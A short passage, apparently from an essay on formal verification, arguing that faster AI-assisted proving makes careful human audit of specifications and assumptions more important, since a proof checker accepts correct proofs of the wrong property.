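Faster proving also makes human review more important. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. A proof checker cannot do this audit, because it accepts a correct proof even when the property proved is the wrong one. AI can help by drafting models and producing examples where a specification gives a surprising result.
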